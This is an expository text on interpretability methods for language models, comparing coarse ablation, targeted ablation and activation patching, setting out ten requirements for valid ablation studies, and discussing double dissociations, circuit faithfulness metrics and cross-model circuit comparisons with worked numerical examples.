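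To support this, they apply the disconnected-part test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching from input 5 into input 1 along the connected part alone gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

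This calculation depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a direction of length one, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. When the vector is rescaled to length one, the patch gives an output of 5, the full effect. This weakens Wu and colleagues' case, although they state that rescaling would strengthen it. Their broader complaint still holds in another form. The toy network has only one output, so the connected part of every direction lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1). After rescaling, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test, so the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network. It is more informative in a real MLP block, where the connected part can point anywhere in 768 dimensions.

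Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the trained direction in the MLP block made the model predict the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they read as a failure to find anything. They point out that logit difference can fall by half without any change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the intact model's average logit difference is about 3.5 here, so the 46.7% drop caused by patching is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three effects of this size would reverse the answer. Both measures are worth reporting, because patching the direction substantially reduces the logit difference but almost never changes which name the model predicts.

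Wu and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of a related experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With thousands of adjustable numbers and one example, a search will nearly always find some direction that produces the desired answer, whatever the block normally does. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, advice that should apply to any direction found by optimisation.

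The two groups agree on several points. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the indirect-object task, they found the same pattern, with success on about 70% of prompts in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP block. Neither group believes the MLP block normally carries the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction between real and misleading directions in the toy network is artificial, because rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the two kinds of direction.

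The repeated search also shows that a target can be too narrow. Patching a trained direction in the combined attention output of layer 8 succeeded on about 48% of prompts, but patching one in any single head of that layer succeeded on none. Patching heads 8.6 and 8.10 together, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying this signal, succeeded on less than 20%. A researcher who tested only single heads and counted only changed answers would have concluded that none of them mattered.

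### The three interventions compared

| | Coarse ablation | Targeted ablation | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher replaces | The output of a layer, a block or a large group of components | A few neurons, a direction, a feature or a connection | An activation, with its value from a chosen second prompt |
| What stays fixed | The prompt, the weights and everything computed before the ablated part | The same, and also the rest of the component's output or its other connections | The prompt, the weights, and any information in the activation that both prompts share |
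| What an effect means | The behaviour needs something the part writes, or later layers fail without a normal input from it | The behaviour is sensitive to this target, given the replacement value | The part carries a difference between the two prompts, and later layers can act on it |
| What no effect means | The model can do without the part on this test, possibly because other parts compensate | The target is unnecessary, the researcher chose the wrong one, or the same information is available elsewhere | The part carries no difference that changes the output by itself, though it may write something both prompts need |
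| Main way it misleads | General damage looks like the loss of one function | An overlapping or badly chosen target affects other functions or switches on a dormant pathway | A result about one pair of prompts looks like a result about the component's whole role |

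## What a valid ablation study of a language model has to show

An ablation study can be invalid even if it removes a small target and uses a sensible replacement value. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audits the common procedure of removing each attention head of GPT-2 small in turn and reporting the heads whose removal does the most damage. It is a small, single-author preprint that covers only GPT-2 small and a six-layer relative, DistilGPT2. But the errors it found are easy to make with any model, and checking for them takes little compute. The whole analysis of GPT-2 small took under four minutes on a computer without a graphics card.

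### An audit of five attention heads

The audit began with a coding error in an existing program that was meant to remove a single head from GPT-2 small. Each layer has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768, multiplies the list by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The program zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers after the multiplication, when each number already combined contributions from all 12 heads.

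Suppose two attention heads produce one number each, a and b, and the output matrix turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Removing the first head means setting a to 0 before the matrix is applied, which gives (b, −b). Setting the matrix's first output to 0 instead gives (0, a − b), which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest.

Huang compared the wrong method with the correct one on a copying task. Each prompt lists four random words and repeats the first three, and the model should produce the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the damage under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057. No head was among the five most damaging under both methods.

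Accuracy was also a poor measure. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on copying and 0% on the comparison task of adding two numbers between 1 and 20. A score of 0% can't fall, and a score near 100% can hide gradual losses, so Huang measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

With the correct method, Huang chose the five most damaging heads on 100 prompts and measured their effects on 100 new ones. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind reached 0.412.

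These heads therefore matter for copying, but they may matter nearly as much for other tasks. Removing them also worsened arithmetic performance by about 0.27 nats, so the difference in effect between the tasks was only 0.139 nats. Nearly 8% of random sets had a difference at least that large (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets equalled or exceeded it (p = 0.274). DistilGPT2's own top five heads passed this test, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

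Arithmetic is a weak comparison because GPT-2 small can't add. If a model never gets a sum right, a fall in the log-probability of the right answer may have little to do with arithmetic. Even a clear difference between the tasks would therefore have been modest evidence of specificity. Huang doesn't claim that the five heads perform induction, and most of them seem unlikely to, since three are in the first layer and an induction head normally depends on a head in an earlier layer.

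### Ten requirements

A study needs to meet the following requirements before it can claim that a part serves one behaviour. Weaker claims need fewer of them.

1. The intervention has to remove the intended part and nothing else. Before each run, Huang's code checks that the right numbers are zero, that all the others are unchanged, and that switching the intervention off restores the original output exactly. Without such a check, a coding error can produce a plausible list of important heads that is almost unrelated to the heads' real effects.

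2. The measure has to be graded and have room to move. Log-probability and logit difference both qualify, and accuracy is worth reporting alongside them. A researcher who relies on accuracy can mistake a task that was already at 0%, or at the level of guessing, for one that the ablation spared.

3. The researcher has to choose the parts on one set of prompts and test them on another. The top five of 144 heads owe their rank partly to measurement error. If all 144 were equally important, the top five would still appear to be about 2.2 standard errors more important than they are. New prompts remove this bias. Huang's new prompts used the same template as the old ones, though, so they couldn't reveal whether the heads matter only for that template.

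4. Matched controls have to show how much damage any similar removal does. One random set isn't enough, because results vary widely between draws, especially in the first layers. A stricter control for size is Kousar and Zia's, which adds a disturbance of the same length with its content scrambled.

5. The study has to include other tasks of similar difficulty that the model can do. Otherwise a researcher can mistake a fragile task for a specific effect, as may have happened with mathematics and trivia. Failing to find a significant drop on the other tasks doesn't show that the ablation spared them, since a small test can miss a real loss. In their study of image models, Kousar and Zia set a margin before the main runs and treated an effect as negligible only if its whole 90% interval fell inside. With a margin of 5 points, a drop of 3 points with an interval from −2 to 8 would not count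 as sparing the task.

6. The researcher has to report general capability, usually as perplexity on ordinary text, or compare ablations that raise perplexity equally. Otherwise general damage can look like the loss of one function.

7. The result has to hold for several sizes of ablation. Han and colleagues found that the damage from removing neurons spread to unrelated tasks as they removed more of them. A researcher who tests many sizes and reports one can choose the size that happens to look most specific.

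8. More than one replacement value is necessary. Damage that appears only with zeros may come from losing a constant that later layers rely on.

9. Joint ablations have to test for redundancy. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that removing five heads that attend to the right name raised accuracy on the indirect-object task by 7 points, while removing five that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points, and the logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. From the separate removals, a researcher would have concluded that the first group was useless or harmful.

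10. A patching test has to change the answer in a direction that the researcher predicted. If a part carries grammatical number, for example, patching it from a singular sentence should reverse the model's preference for a plural verb, which general damage is unlikely to do.

Huang's audit meets the first four requirements. It used only zero ablation, which Huang acknowledges as a limit. The figure of 0.412 is an average over heads removed one at a time, so the experiment does not show what removing all five together would do.

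### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose a researcher suspects that one MLP block handles both subject-verb agreement (task A) and the indirect-object task (task B), which the model does equally well. The researcher uses one set of prompts to choose a set of neurons in the block for each task, then removes each set and tests both tasks on new prompts.

| Parts removed | Points lost on A | Points lost on B |
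|---|---|---|
| The whole block | 60 | 55 |
| Set 1, chosen for A | 40 | 3 |
| Set 2, chosen for B | 4 | 35 |
| Random sets of the same size, average | 5 | 6 |

If the researcher had only tested removing the whole block, the result on A would have suggested that the block handles agreement, and the result on B that it handles indirect objects.

The specificity gap for the two targeted sets is 40 − 4 = 36 points for A and 35 − 3 = 32 points for B. The whole block has no such gap, because there is only one block to remove. The off-target losses of 3 and 4 points are no larger than the losses from random sets. With 200 prompts and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a score is about 2.8 points, so the differences among losses of 3, 4, 5 and 6 points are too small to interpret.

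This pattern is a double dissociation. The term comes from neuropsychology, where it means that one lesion impairs a first function and spares a second, while another lesion does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

A double dissociation is stronger than a single one because it rules out an explanation based only on the amount of damage. Suppose each ablation did only general damage, and more damage always meant a larger loss on both tasks. Set 1 causes a larger loss on A than set 2 does (40 against 4), so set 1 must do more damage. But set 2 causes a larger loss on B than set 1 does (35 against 3), so set 2 must also do more damage than set 1, which is a contradiction. The argument works even if one task is far more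 fragile than the other, because it only compares losses on the same task. With set 1 alone, the researcher could not have ruled out that A is simply more fragile.

The separate effects of removing the two sets add up to a drop of 44 points on A and 38 on B, which is 16 and 17 points less than the drop from removing the whole block. The difference could come from other neurons in the block, from general damage, or from neurons in one set that compensate when the other is removed. Removing both sets together would help to distinguish these explanations. If scores fell by 60 and 55 points, the sets would probably be partly redundant, and if they fell by 44 and 38, the rest of the block would have to explain the difference.

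A double dissociation can also arise by chance if a researcher tries enough ablations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a neural network with a single mechanism that still showed apparent double dissociations, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose that the loss on A minus the loss on B varies between random sets with a standard deviation of 8 points and a mean near zero. Among 1,000 random sets, the most extreme set in each direction would hurt one task about 26 points more than the other. Testing those two sets on new prompts would not expose the problem, because the differences are real. A better safeguard is to choose each set for a reason other than its selectivity, then compare its selectivity with that of many random sets.

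### Why selective damage doesn't reveal a function

Even a clean double dissociation does not show what the removed parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 used in several early home computers. They simulated the chip, removed each transistor in turn, and checked whether it could still run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

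Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 could each be removed without stopping any game, 1,560 each stopped all three games when removed, and the other 385 each stopped one or two. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition and are not specific to any game. For example, if Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games to use a certain instruction, every transistor needed only for that instruction would look specific to Donkey Kong, even though removing it would also stop a fourth game that used the instruction.

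Language models raise the same problem. Neurons that seem specific to arithmetic may carry out an operation that the other test tasks don't use. Adding tasks helps, but no list of tasks covers everything a model can do. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Patching between two prompts that differ in one detail comes closer to that than testing a whole task does.

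Removing a single transistor from the chip stopped every game in 44% of cases, while language models usually tolerate the loss of a single component much better. We therefore can't use the chip results to estimate how often a selective ablation will mislead in a transformer. They do show that selective damage can be real and reproducible even when the description of the part is wrong.

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, found a double dissociation in a neural network that read both concrete and abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains how it arose. The network learned to map written words to meanings using feed-forward connections, which carry information from the word to its meaning, and recurrent connections, which feed activity back. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended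 less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words, even though neither set of connections was a module for one type of word.

A version with made-up numbers shows how a difference of degree can look like a complete separation. Suppose the network reads a word correctly when its total support is at least 0.5:

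| Word type | Support from feed-forward connections | Support from recurrent connections |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Abstract | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Removing the feed-forward connections lowers support to 0.7 for concrete words, which the network can still read, and to 0.3 for abstract words, which it cannot. When the recurrent connections are removed instead, the network can read abstract words but not concrete ones. Accuracy therefore shows a perfect double dissociation, although both types of word use both sets of connections. A graded measure would reveal this overlap, because each removal lowers support for both types.

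The evidence in the invented study therefore supports the claim that A depends more on set 1 and B more on set 2. It doesn't establish that A and B have separate mechanisms, or that set 1 represents grammatical number. Chater argues that no general principle lets researchers reliably infer the structure of a cognitive system from a double dissociation, and that they have to judge each case on its merits and with other evidence.

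### How circuit scores depend on the experiment

Circuits can supply some of that evidence. When researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient, they call the share of the model's performance that remains its faithfulness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that define such a test:

- the level of detail, such as heads or neurons
- whether the ablation replaces whole components, single connections or complete paths
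- the replacement value
- the token positions it covers
- whether it destroys a normal run or restores a corrupted one
- whether it targets the circuit or everything else.

Seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

The researchers retested the indirect-object circuit, which had retained 87% of the full model's logit difference. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, this score rose well above 100%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, so the new test matches their claim more closely than the original did. Using values from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. The score also rose as they averaged over more reference prompts, and it depended on the order in which a sentence mentioned the two names.

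The score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before dividing or calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so the first method gives 100%. But the circuit retains 75% on the first prompt and 300% on the second, so the second method gives 187.5%, and the circuit isn't close to the full model on either prompt. The real circuit's scores also varied widely, reaching tens of thousands of percent on some prompts, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. Because an average can hide large failures, researchers should also report how the scores vary between prompts.

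Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. The researchers demonstrated this with a small transformer whose weights come directly from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical value, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed imperfect on this model and a similar one because they used resample ablation, while earlier researchers had judged them against the circuit for zero ablation. All three were perfect when judged against the circuit for resample ablation.

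### Comparing a circuit with alternatives

A faithfulness score is easier to interpret against a standard. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits against three strict standards. Under equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. Under independence, the model's performance with the circuit removed should be unrelated to the full model's performance. Under minimality, removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. They estimated the effect of removing an irrelevant connection by adding random paths to the circuit and then cutting them.

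| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits written directly into the weights | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two GPT-2 circuits failed every test, but both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The failures mostly mean that the circuits are incomplete and contain unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could cut about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

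A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test finds no difference, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one. Failing either test is therefore more informative than passing it.

They also found that the damage from removing a circuit can be misleading by itself. When they replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than replacing the entire model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw something similar with the heads of the indirect-object circuit. This may be because a partly replaced model mixes signals from two prompts, while a fully replaced one receives consistent signals. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, which a study using only one replacement value could not have shown.

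### Comparing circuits between models

Claims that two models share a circuit need the same care. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a model that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The overlap was 0.666, where 1 means identical lists, which looks like good evidence for a shared circuit.

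Most of the overlap in heads between the two models came from how the code handled ties. Each model had 1,024 heads, many with equal scores, and the code always chose the lowest-numbered head in a tie, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. They also compared groups of connections and found an overlap of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from a random baseline. They recommend that researchers report the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline along with the method for finding the circuit.

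The same study contains an ablation with unusually selective effects. Some proofs needed one logical rule and others needed several. Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared in the circuit for a multi-rule task but not in the circuits for the corresponding single-rule tasks. In the sparse model, accuracy on the multi-rule tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or above.

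The selection method probably explains part of this. Each single-rule circuit can do its task without the rest of the model, so removing components outside it should do little harm. Multi-rule proofs may also be more fragile. When Sheng and Fu compared smaller groups matched by layer, type and score, selectivity varied by task. The result is good evidence that multi-rule proofs need extra components, but weaker evidence that those components combine the rules.

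### A ladder of claims

Huang arranges causal claims on a ladder. Correlation is at the bottom, followed by decodability (a probe can read a property from the activations), an effect of intervening, a specific causal contribution and finally a mechanistic role. Huang places the five heads in GPT-2 small on the third rung, because their effect beats matched controls but isn't reliably specific. The upper part of the ladder is worth dividing further:

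| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Removing the part changes behaviour on this task | A verified ablation, a graded measure and new prompts |
| The part matters more than similar parts | The same, with many matched controls |
| The part matters more to this task than to others | Ablations of each task's parts tested on the other tasks, similar difficulty, a check on general capability, and several sizes and replacement values |
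| The part carries a particular piece of information that later layers use | Patching between prompts that differ only in that information, with a predicted change in the answer |
| The part does a stated job in a circuit | Evidence of what it reads and writes, joint ablations, a test of sufficiency under a stated method, and successful predictions about new kinds of prompts |

The rows aren't strictly cumulative. An early block may carry the difference between two names and pass it on to later layers even though nearly every other task also needs that block. Such a block would meet the standard in the fourth row but not the third. The layers that Nepal and colleagues linked to mathematics meet the standard in the second row, since removing them did more harm than removing most other layers, but the evidence for the third is incomplete. The invented study meets the standard in the third row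 if its result also holds for other sizes and replacement values and the model keeps its general capability.

### When a coarse ablation is enough

Coarse ablation suits questions that don't require specificity, such as those that arise in pruning, where engineers remove parts of a model to make it smaller or faster. An engineer who wants to delete a layer needs to know how much performance will fall, and why it falls is secondary. Kousar and Zia warn that a score that reflects a block's position instead of its content can lead engineers to remove the wrong parts. This probably matters most when they train the model further after pruning, because training may repair a disturbance more easily than it replaces a lost computation. Engineers should also test the exact combination they plan to remove, since removing several parts together can do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

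Coarse ablation is also useful as a first screen. Removing each block of GPT-2 small in turn takes a small fraction of the compute needed to remove each neuron in turn, and a researcher can then look more closely at the blocks that matter. A screen of single blocks will miss functions with a backup in another layer, so removing some groups of blocks is also worthwhile.

The third use is to test whether a part matters to a task at all. A coarse ablation that doesn't hurt performance can be more informative for this than one that does. If removing an MLP block from GPT-2 small leaves the logit difference on a task unchanged on every prompt, the model can do that task without any of the block's 3,072 neurons, even if they contribute when they are present.
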